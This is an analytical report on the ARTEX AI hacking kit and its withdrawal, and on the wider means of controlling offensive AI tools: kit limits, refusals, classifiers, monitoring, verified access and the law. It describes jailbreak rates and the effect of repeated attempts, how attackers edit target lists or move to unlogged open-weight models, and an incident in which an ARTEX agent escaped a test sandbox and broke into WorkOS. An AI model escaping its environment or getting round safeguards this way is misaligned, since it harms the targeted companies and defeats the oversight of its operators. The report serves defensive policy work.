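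In November the security company ThreatBook claimed to own ARTEX and began selling access to ARTEX Pro, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). This complicates the developer's explanation, because closing the source is a reasonable response to misuse but also what a business would do before charging for the software. It is unclear how ThreatBook's claim fits with Autumn-27's announcement. Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to the attacks.

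### One count, two opposite conclusions

Scans in early November found roughly 1,500 public ARTEX consoles, so the withdrawal didn't end the kit's use. It may still have reduced that use, but measuring the effect would require knowing how many consoles there would have been without it.

We can't tell from Check Point's count of 1,608 whether the withdrawal reduced or increased the total. If the total would otherwise have been 3,000, the withdrawal cut it by nearly half, but if it would have been only 1,200 and news of the withdrawal made people rush to save a copy, the withdrawal added about 400.

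A server count from September would help show the withdrawal's effect, but the earliest of the November counts dates from 27 days after it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, after a surge of intrusions in October. Even a complete record of those months would be hard to interpret, because CrowdStrike's report that the free kit had worked against banks came out one day before the withdrawal. The publicity may have attracted users just as the official download page disappeared.

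CyberStrikeAI offers a rough comparison because its free official version stayed up until 26 November. The Hacker News' *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru saw 21 addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February. Judging by Shadowserver's figures, there were about 250 on 23 November, twelve times as many, though the two organisations may count differently. That day ARTEX had about 3,650 servers, although its developer had withdrawn it more than six weeks earlier. So a kit can spread widely without an official download page, but ARTEX might have been even more common if its page had stayed up.

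If Autumn-27 had withdrawn ARTEX on 19 August, 24 days after its release, fewer copies would have existed. There would have been about 3,900 forks by then if the 12,000 had accumulated evenly, or 375 if they had doubled every ten days. Either number would have been enough to keep the code available if one holder was willing to republish it. The earlier withdrawal would have helped because fewer people had heard of ARTEX in August and a latecomer would have had more trouble finding a copy he trusted.

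The developer would also have needed a reason to act in August, but the misuse became public only in October. A builder who wants to prevent misuse probably has to decide before publishing anything, as Happe and colleagues recommend.

GitHub should know when people made each fork, which could help show whether the withdrawal slowed the spread of ARTEX. It probably did if new forks of ARTEX copies fell sharply after 8 October while forks of PentAGI and similar kits did not. Scanning companies could also record which version each console runs. If most operators still run the code from early October, the end of official maintenance will matter more over time.

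### CyberStrikeAI and the verified enterprise

ThreatBook had more warning than Autumn-27. In February 2026, Amazon described an attacker who had used Claude and DeepSeek to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. The Hacker News reported in March that Team Cymru had found he also used CyberStrikeAI, a kit that connects models to more than 100 security tools. ThreatBook says it acquired the kit in September, six months after researchers had publicly tied it to this criminal campaign. The company then maintained the free version for about two more months.

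ThreatBook withdrew that version on 26 November, citing the growing use of such frameworks by attackers worldwide. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company kept a closed edition with more advanced features. It offers this edition only to verified enterprises and reserves the right to cut off customers who misuse it. ThreatBook also warned people against forks, which could compromise their security. That is good advice given how many poisoned tools are in circulation, though it also steers people towards the paid product.

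Customer checks of this kind should exclude an anonymous thief with a stolen credit card. They are less suited to excluding attackers who work for a state, because some of them work for real security companies. According to The Hacker News, the security researcher Will Thomas said that CyberStrikeAI's original developer had dealt with firms that have known ties to China's Ministry of State Security. The developer had dealt with Knownsec, which the security firm DomainTools describes, based on leaked documents, as a contractor to Chinese intelligence and the military. Such a contractor could truthfully present itself as an enterprise that does security work.

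Verification also happens once, when the customer signs up, but the owner of each target has to give permission for an attack. A legitimate testing firm with one dishonest employee would pass. ThreatBook could use its right to revoke access to stop the employee, but only if it can see what he does and the software stops working when the licence is withdrawn. Neither is guaranteed if the program runs on the customer's own machine.

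CyberStrikeAI could still become a better natural experiment than ARTEX, because Shadowserver's count three days before the withdrawal provides a baseline that ARTEX lacks. Weekly counts through the winter, compared with those for PentAGI or HexStrike, would show whether new installations slow down. The total alone wouldn't show much at first, because deleting a project from GitHub doesn't switch off servers that already run it.

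### What a code host can do

According to the published accounts, the owners made both withdrawals. None mentions GitHub removing the forks of ARTEX, and people were still updating those forks five weeks later, when the FBI issued its alert.

GitHub's rules may explain why. GitHub revised them in 2021, after an argument over its removal of attack code aimed at Microsoft Exchange, an email server made by GitHub's parent company. The revised rules expressly allowed dual-use security tools. They prohibited using GitHub in direct support of an unlawful attack, for example to deliver malware to victims, and let GitHub restrict a dual-use project in rare cases of widespread abuse of this kind. A criminal who downloads ARTEX and runs it from a rented server no longer needs GitHub, so GitHub has no obvious ground to act under that wording.

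A code host, unlike the developer, can disable all of a project's linked forks at once. If GitHub had done so on 8 October, it would have removed most of the copies that a beginner could find with a simple search. It would not have removed copies on people's own disks or on other sites, and somebody would have had to keep looking for renamed uploads. The removal would have had little effect on state groups. But many forum members apparently need help with basic setup, and some of them might have given up or moved to another kit.

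Ending public access to the code would have hindered researchers, among others, because they need copies to recognise the software in a scan or in a victim's records. Putting the code behind a login and a short application would have preserved their access, but somebody would have had to read the applications.

### Cobalt Strike

Criminals were using security testers' software long before ARTEX. The usual comparison is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that testers use to control machines after breaking into them. Its American owner, Fortra, charges several thousand dollars a year per user and vets buyers. Criminals obtained it anyway, largely by disabling the licence check in older versions and sharing the cracked copies.

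In spring 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare providers share information about threats, to disrupt the servers and domains that criminals used with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation against 690 IP addresses running unauthorised copies, and internet providers took down 593 of them. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years.

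This is a much better result than any yet reported for an open-source kit. But it is Fortra's count of the misuse of its own product, and it doesn't measure attacks. Some criminals will have hidden their servers better or switched to free alternatives. Censys found one such alternative, the open-source AdaptixC2, on some of the ARTEX hosts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*.

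The success against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike would be difficult to repeat with ARTEX. Fortra never gave the public permission to copy Cobalt Strike, so it can treat every cracked copy as an infringement and go to court. An open-source licence gives everyone permission to copy, change and republish the code, so closing the source later normally affects only new versions.

The two programs also communicate differently. Machines that an attacker controls with Cobalt Strike have to report to a server, usually over the internet, where investigators can find it and ask the hosting company to shut it down. ARTEX sends its agents' traffic outwards, and its console can stay behind a firewall. If investigators went after exposed consoles, they would catch careless operators, but the others would learn to hide theirs.

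ThreatBook's paid editions bring both kits closer to Fortra's model, but only for features that the free versions never had. ThreatBook may be able to limit access to those features, but not to the code that thousands of people already have.

### Fixes, prices and time

The arguments for leaving copies online are that removal takes away the fixes but leaves the capability, and that small firms need affordable security testing.

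Attackers could still use ARTEX after its withdrawal. The certificate thief reported by Check Point began his ARTEX campaign on 14 October, six days later. Korea JoongAng Daily had predicted this, noting that earlier downloads would work whether or not the developer released updates. Volunteers still fix the tool, but they maintain separate variants. If one of them made ARTEX enforce its limits on which systems it may attack, more than 130 other versions would still lack the change.

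Defenders benefit from some of the flaws that remain unfixed. Check Point could read ten operators' databases because the operators had misconfigured their consoles, and ARTEX's conspicuous traffic helps victims notice it. An active developer might have fixed both problems. It matters who is still improving these kits, because Google's researchers expected stealthier, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Help Net Security's article of 9 November.

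WorkOS, which provides software services to developers, is an unusually good example of affordable testing. A researcher was running ARTEX in a benchmark when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and broke into an internal WorkOS sales application. The application accepted a predictable credential meant for local development and did not limit how much data a visitor could extract. The researcher came forward and deleted the customer data. WorkOS then began using ARTEX to test its own systems.

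WorkOS, a defender, found ARTEX useful and could still get it after the withdrawal. This supports the argument that testing with ARTEX is valuable, but weakens the argument that withdrawal deprives lawful users of it. A small firm without security staff is less able than WorkOS to judge whether a stranger's fork is safe. Nobody knows how many such firms used ARTEX, because a scan can't distinguish them from attackers.

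The two arguments for leaving copies online, that withdrawal does little against attackers and that it hurts small firms, are also in some tension. If other free kits are nearly as good as ARTEX, withdrawing it achieves little against attackers, but small firms can use those kits too. If ARTEX is so much better that small firms suffer without it, attackers who lose it should suffer as well. Lawful users are hurt more than attackers mainly because they respect the withdrawal or are more cautious about unofficial copies. That harm is real, but smaller than the loss of all affordable testing.

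Critics of open release reply that maintenance, ease of use and timing matter even when copies survive. The evidence on maintenance is mixed. A harness that nobody repairs may eventually stop working with new model services, but newer models alone made cochise far more successful. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft observed that attackers can add whatever tools they like to ARTEX, so they can also extend the kit without its developer.

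Ease of use probably matters more, at least for beginners. Attackers could already connect a model to a scanner themselves, as GTG-1002 did in 2025, but ARTEX saved them that work. Withdrawing it makes it a little harder to find a copy that works and isn't malicious, while the translations and the commercial version have the opposite effect.

Delay helps only if defenders use the time. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 28.65 million new passwords and keys in public GitHub code in 2025, according to Help Net Security. About 64% of the working ones it found in 2022 still worked four years later. Keeping ARTEX away from attackers until the spring would do little for a company that has ignored a leaked key since 2022, though it could do more for one that needs a few more months to finish checking its forgotten supplier portals. On balance, the critics are right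 that the release date matters, but most of the advantage of delay was gone by 8 October.

### Limits written into the kit

A builder can also publish a kit and limit what it will do. NeuroSploit, the open-source kit that dos Santos tested, has more of these limits than most. It rejects any target that the operator hasn't authorised, and it detects disguised forms of a forbidden address. It requires explicit authorisation to change an account's settings, records the original state first and confirms afterwards that it has restored it. It looks for ways an intruder could keep access but doesn't set any up.

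| Limit | What it prevents in a lawful test | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only authorised targets | Straying onto another company's systems | Authorise the victim as a target |
| Asks before making changes | Damage to the client's network | Approve the changes |
| Checks the lockout rule before guessing passwords | Locking out the client's staff | Keep it, because it makes him less conspicuous |
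| Proves that password data can be copied by taking one low-value account's | Exposing everyone's passwords | Remove the limit from the code |
| Keeps a log that reveals tampering | Disputes about what the tester did | Delete the log |

Only one of the five limits requires the attacker to alter the software. The main limit, on targets, depends on a list that the operator writes, so it stops the agent from disobeying the operator but doesn't stop an operator who lies.

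These limits are still worth having. If a kit enforced them, lawful testing would be safer, though criminal use wouldn't be much harder. The researcher whose agent broke into WorkOS didn't want to attack it, and a strict list of permitted targets might have prevented the breach. ARTEX lets operators write such rules but, as CERT-EU warned, doesn't enforce them by technical means.

A stronger version would require proof from the target's owner, so an attacker could no longer just type in the victim's name. The kit could generate a random code and not start until that code appeared on the target's website. Only someone who controls the site should be able to post the code there. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already check control of a domain this way.

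In open-source software, though, the check is a few lines of code that the user can delete, and a coding agent can find them. Honest testers would keep the check and put up with the inconvenience. It also wouldn't fit some of their work, such as testing a machine on an internal network with no website, or a supplier's server that the client uses but doesn't own.

The check becomes much harder to remove if the kit runs on the seller's computers and the customer never receives its source code. ThreatBook or any other seller could offer a kit this way. Testers would have to trust the seller with a list of their clients' weaknesses, which many would refuse to do. The check also wouldn't stop an attacker who had already broken into the victim's website and wanted to go further, because he could post the verification code there himself.

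## Controls on model access: refusals, bans and verified users

Customers of a hosted model never get a copy, and the provider can end their access at any time, as would be the case with a hosted tool kit. Most public kits contain no model, so they need either a hosted one or an open-weight substitute. If an ARTEX operator loses access to the model, the rest of the kit can't choose the next step.

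Cutting off an attacker's access to the model stops the kit, unless the attacker can switch to another model. Providers try to cut attackers off by training models to refuse, watching traffic, banning accounts, checking identities and limiting what a stolen key can do.

### Refusals and classifiers

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. This training changes the model's parameters, so anyone who has the parameters can remove the refusals with further training. Providers of hosted models also use classifiers, separate AI systems that read the traffic and can stop the main model from answering.

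Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity and other subjects. When one detected a request related to hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its hacking tests, in which nobody tried to evade them. In a separate public contest, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works for nearly any request. That is about six months of work for one person, and criminals and state groups together could spend much longer. The UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

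In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement if the tests resemble what attackers do. But an attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would get through at least once 59% of the time. Refusals are much more effective if the provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

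Refusal rates also depend on what testers ask for. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten tasks in which an agent had to develop an exploit. The non-profit SaferAI got no refusals on the offensive tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's exploit-development tasks. Refusals are generally weak where a user claims permission that the provider can't check.

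### Monitoring and bans

A classifier that checks one request at a time can't detect that the same account scanned forty companies last week, so a provider has to keep records to find such patterns. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Business customers objected to the storage, and Anthropic has partly given way. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, describes a system in which customers store the records in their own cloud and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention. Customer review should work against a rogue employee or someone who has stolen the company's key, because the customer wants to catch them. It would be a poor check on a customer that is itself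 the attacker, so the protection depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

OpenAI says it has added monitoring to Astra that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also claims, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented its agent's break-in at Hugging Face. The testing is weak evidence because OpenAI ran it and already knew what the agent had done.

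The best evidence that monitoring catches attackers is the accounts providers have banned, such as the 832 that Anthropic studied. How much a ban achieves depends on how hard it is to get another account. An attacker can be back the same day if a new account requires only an email address and a payment card, but if it requires a passport and a live photograph, he has to borrow or steal somebody's identity, and he may lose the use of that identity if he is banned again. Providers could measure how well bans work by reporting how many banned attackers they recognised again within a month.

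### Keys that expire

An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need his own account. The owner can revoke the key after noticing the theft, but an expiry date or a spending cap limits its use even if nobody notices.

The thief who took METR's key used it for three weeks. If the key had expired after seven days, he would have had a week at most, unless he found its replacement in the same exposed app. A spending cap can stop a thief sooner. The thief who supplied the reseller Jet Night ran up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours, or about $2,000 a minute, so a cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped him in about 30 seconds. But a cap this low could also shut down the owner's own product on a busy day. Caps also limit only the loss on each key, so a group with thousands of keys can still get a lot of model use by using each one a little.

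Keys belonging to verified security teams are especially worth stealing because the models refuse those teams less. Anthropic and OpenAI both protect such keys more strictly than ordinary ones. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, members of its lowest tier can use only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use stored keys at all. Their programs will instead have to prove their identity to get a short-lived credential. OpenAI tells users of GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, to check that their requests come from a network address on an approved list. A thief then can't use a stolen key from his own server, though he might be able to use it from a machine he has taken over inside the customer's network.

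### One model under two names

Verified access is an attempt to meet the hardest of the four conditions set out earlier, that lawful users should lose less than attackers. Anthropic sells one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5.1, which will look for flaws in software but passes requests for exploits, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs to Anthropic's weaker Opus models. Mythos 5.1 does more of this work, but only for people Anthropic has vetted.

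In early December 2026, the Cyber Verification Program had three tiers, which covered Mythos and the newer Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
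| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

To be verified, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also attest that it has run background checks on its staff and that they use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. A testing firm shows that it does this work through an accreditation, membership of a recognised industry body or public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm that has none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report with the confidential parts removed. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

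Some things stay forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

These checks establish who the customer is, but not whether a target's owner has agreed to a test. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and Anthropic accepts that confirmation without verifying it. ThreatBook's customer checks have the same gap, but Anthropic runs the model itself, so it can monitor what most members do and withdraw access immediately.

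Anthropic also serves companies it hasn't vetted so closely. *Claude Security*, a product for business customers, has used Mythos 5 to scan their code since August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users receive findings and suggested repairs but can't give the model their own instructions. This removes most ways of steering it towards an attack. The findings still describe flaws, however, so the arrangement relies on customers scanning only their own code.

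### Astra and Daybreak

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The group included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access program. OpenAI wouldn't name the companies (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders can't judge how well it chose them.

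Everyone else applies through Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, which has two tiers of trusted access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking whether a fix works. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply for it. Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key.

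What approval unlocks depends on the model. At the end of November the rules were as follows.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
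| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

In September, OpenAI said that Blue users would get access after the first testers. Almost three months later, Astra refused Blue users less often only if they were in an organisation that also had Red approval, so independent researchers were still waiting.

Approved users have to turn on the reduced refusals, and some safeguards remain even then. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell access or pass it on to customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI's list of controls: identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Like Anthropic, OpenAI relies on the user's word that they have permission to test a system.

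### What lawful testers object to

The most common complaint is that safeguards block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

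False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier flags 95% of malicious sessions and 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, it would flag 95 malicious ones and 1,998 honest ones, or about 21 honest sessions for every malicious one. A provider that banned everyone it flagged would mostly ban honest users, which is a good reason to pass flagged requests to a weaker model instead.

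Anthropic says users of its coding agent can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Some of that reduction comes from a rule change that allows the new version to look for flaws, so the figure doesn't show that the classifiers have become 60% better at telling attackers from testers.

Testers disagree about whether verification is a good remedy. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, and welcomes a system that recognises people who work under their own names. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports being blocked over what he considered a harmless question about settings in a programming tool. Anthropic approved him within days, after checks he found weak, and the model then did work that his approval expressly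 excluded. Fast approval is convenient for honest researchers, but it also suggests that someone dishonest could have been approved without much trouble. Both accounts date from the program's early months, before Anthropic introduced the present tiers and their stricter checks.

The heavier checks also make access harder for legitimate security testers. A freelance penetration tester can't get the Red tier from either company as an individual. Testing firms mostly work for clients, which at Anthropic requires joining the program and then getting a further approval for each service they offer. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. A large American bank can meet all these conditions more easily than a two-person firm in Nairobi that tests the systems of local clinics. If that firm gives up on getting access, it will probably use an open-weight model, as Hugging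 Face did when Claude refused to help it.

### The models on attackers' consoles

Attackers have the same alternative. In its November alert, the FBI reported that Chinese models are the most common on ARTEX consoles that attackers control, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate. The FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, their relatively low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The reported mix of models matches the ten databases that Check Point read, though the FBI may have drawn on the same ones.

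The reasons the FBI gives for attackers choosing Flash have different consequences for control. If they choose it because it is cheap, stricter refusals at Anthropic or OpenAI hardly affect them, since they wouldn't have paid for those models anyway. If they choose it because it doesn't refuse, refusals elsewhere are working in the sense that they push attackers towards a less capable model, as happened with the operator whom Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Price probably matters at least as much as refusals to people who use 36 billion tokens in two weeks.

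Many people rent open-weight models from DeepSeek or another host, which could monitor and ban attackers as Anthropic does. But a ban by one host would achieve little, because anyone may offer the same model, and an attacker whom every host has banned can still run it on rented hardware. Help Net Security reports that skilled forum members are moving to open-weight models and running them where no provider keeps logs.

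### Four to seven months

How much an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models trail the best hosted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the gap at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and looked for an earlier hosted model with a similar score. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

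AISI also ran the models through its 32-step simulated attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best models on that test, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which supports the lower end of the range.

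The estimate is based on past results. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. If the gap held, an open-weight model would match them between August and November, but AISI warned that its results don't predict this. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was still well behind on CAISI's test of exploit development for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, scoring 21.4% compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

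The open-weight models are cheap enough that an attacker can make up some of the difference with more attempts. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so about 70 V4-Pro runs cost as much as one Opus 4.5 run. The extra runs won't help if they all stop at the same step, and V4-Pro's average run stopped early.

Most ARTEX attackers don't seem to need the best open-weight model, let alone the best hosted one. They prefer the cheaper Flash models, and their agents got in mostly through weak passwords and publicly exposed files. Delaying access to Mythos by a few months protects companies that have already fixed their known weaknesses, since attackers would have to find a new one, but it doesn't protect companies that still have weak passwords or exposed files.

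Defenders can use the delay to look for such weaknesses first, as Mozilla did in Firefox with Mythos Preview. But the delay starts when the new model appears, and most defenders get access later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group in April and opened scans with its successor to business customers on 21 August, at least 16 weeks later. That is nearly all of the shortest delay that AISI estimates and more than half of the longest. The business customers had benefited indirectly if the first group repaired software those customers use. But they had between almost no time and about three and a half months left to scan their own code, repair it and install the repairs.

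### Testing with the tools that attackers have

If access controls gain only a few months, it matters a great deal whether the provider knew what the model could do when it released it. If dos Santos's results are even roughly right, a test with a bare command line would badly underestimate a model that attackers can connect to ARTEX. Before a release, a provider should therefore follow Davidson and colleagues' advice to test with the best enhancements available, which here means the kits an attacker can get, and test again when those kits improve.

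Old measurements of how much a tool kit helps aren't a safe guide to a new model, which may need some tools less and benefit more from others, so the kit needs to be tested again with that model. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with a Pokémon game even with extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it with almost none. In another game, though, a file for keeping notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

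The test also has to separate what a model can do from what its safeguards let through. CAISI measured the capabilities of hosted models with the providers' outer safeguards switched off, then measured refusals on the public versions. Anthropic did something similar before releasing Fable 5.1, and hired two outside organisations to attack the safeguards. If a provider tested only the protected version, a single new jailbreak could invalidate its results.

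The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. That doesn't commit OpenAI to testing again when a kit like ARTEX appears. The framework also concentrates on "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the intrusions described here comes close to that scale. A new kit could make ordinary theft much cheaper without giving OpenAI a reason under this definition to reassess the model, though the company says its safeguards also cover lesser harms.

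Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after the Hugging Face break-in. In August OpenAI also promised to adapt its safeguards to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk. An attacker's tool kit is surely part of that environment, so the new version would be a natural place to specify which changes in public kits require a new test. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower risk category of its own *Frontier Compliance Framework*, although the model was better at hacking than any the company had previously released. The reliability of that classification also depends on the tools used in the tests behind it.

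Testing again wouldn't cost much. Dos Santos paid $112 for one run of Opus 4.8 with his harness. At that price, ten runs with each of five public kits would cost $5,600 in model fees, plus staff time to set up the kits and check the results. A provider could do this every few months, and whenever a new kit spreads as quickly as ARTEX did.

If a new tool kit let attackers do much more damage with a hosted model, the provider could tighten its classifiers or restrict some abilities to verified users that same week. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies after release, so it has to account for better kits beforehand. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, and CAISI published its assessment three weeks after the model's release.

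## What the law says about making, sharing and using such tools

Model providers and code hosts can set conditions only for their own users. Governments can regulate everyone else, but they have to define in advance which tools or conduct they mean, and the same software may be used for both authorised testing and theft.

This section applies criminal law, export control and AI law to one hypothetical case. A developer in Munich publishes a penetration-testing kit under an open-source licence. Like ARTEX, the kit contains no model. A stranger in Leeds forks it and publishes the fork. A third person connects the fork to an open-weight model, breaks into a bank in Frankfurt and copies its customers' records.

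### Criminal law on tools

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* that with these harnesses "you only need the intent to be successful". Criminal law on tools also depends largely on intent, so the attacker's liability is the easy question. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on computer crime, obliges its parties to punish intentional access to a computer system "without right". The attacker chose the target and started the agent, so it doesn't help him that the agent typed the commands.

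The convention lets a country limit the offence to access that involves "infringing security measures", and Germany does so. If the bank had left the files open to everyone, as many victims of these kits did, copying them might not be this particular offence, but logging in with a password found in one of them would be.

The developer and the person who forked the kit did not break into any systems, so the question is whether making or sharing it is itself a crime. Four laws treat this question similarly.

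| Law | What the tool must be | State of mind | Protection for authorised testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | "designed or adapted primarily" for an offence | Intent that it be used for an offence | Express exclusion |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, Article 11 | Same | Same | Same |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any "article", including data | Intent, or for a supplier, belief that criminal use is "likely" | None written in, but access with permission is no offence |
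| German Criminal Code, section 202c | A program whose purpose is an offence | Preparing an offence | The Constitutional Court's narrow reading of "purpose" |

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) exempts making or distributing a program for purposes "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". According to the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime Explanatory Report* (2001), the drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove that. They also rejected covering every program that a criminal might use. They settled on programs designed "primarily" for crime, and expected this wording to exclude most dual-use tools. The report also says that "making available" includes putting a program online. The developer and the forker have both done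 that, so their liability depends on the kit's purpose and their own.

Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2009, when people who worked with security software challenged section 202c. It held that the section covers a program only if someone wrote or changed it for a criminal purpose and there are outward signs of that purpose. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, isn't enough. The Munich developer should therefore fall outside the section if he really built the kit for testers.

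This gives some value to the limits that builders write into their kits. A list of permitted targets barely hinders an attacker, who can edit it, but it is evidence of what the author intended. Removing it can also count against someone who forks the kit. If the man in Leeds removes the list and adds functions for hiding from the victim's security software, he has arguably "adapted" the kit for crime, and the list of changes in his repository records what he did.

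If he changes nothing, British law is still stricter than the others, because it makes supplying a tool an offence if the supplier merely believes that criminal use is likely. In August he could have said he had no idea that it was likely, but that would be harder to say after the FBI's alert of 13 November.

It is less clear whether misuse has to be likely across all downloads or for each one. If one downloader in twenty is a criminal, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 downloaders is, but each download, taken alone, is probably innocent. If the overall chance counts, nobody in Britain could safely share a popular testing tool. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance points towards judging each download, since under it prosecutors should consider whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and available through legitimate channels. A forker whose copy circulates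 mainly on a criminal forum would have a weak case under either reading.

Skills raise a problem that legislators can't have expected, because a skill may contain nothing but instructions in ordinary language. In Britain such a skill is data, so it can be an "article". The Budapest Convention refers to a "device, including a computer program", and elsewhere describes a program as "suitable to cause a computer system to perform a function", which fits a skill quite well once an agent loads it. Germany's Section 202c covers only computer programs and passwords or other security codes, and German courts are not allowed to extend a criminal statute by analogy. Such a skill, the most easily copied part of a kit, could therefore fall outside the German offence.

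The treaties give countries the least leeway on stolen keys. A country may opt out of most of Article 6, and the United States has partly done so for tools designed to damage data or disrupt systems. But no country may opt out of punishing the sale or distribution of passwords, access codes and similar data when the seller intends them to be used for an offence. A stolen key to a hosted model fits that description. The dual-use problem is also much smaller here, since hardly anyone has an honest reason to sell another company's key. A service such as Jet Night, which resells the use of keys without handing them over, fits the wording less neatly, though its operators may well be guilty of fraud or illegal access.

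ARTEX's developer is subject to Chinese law. In serious cases, Article 285 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to supply programs made specially for intrusion, or to supply any program to someone the supplier knows is breaking into systems. Publishing a general testing kit for strangers doesn't obviously meet either description.

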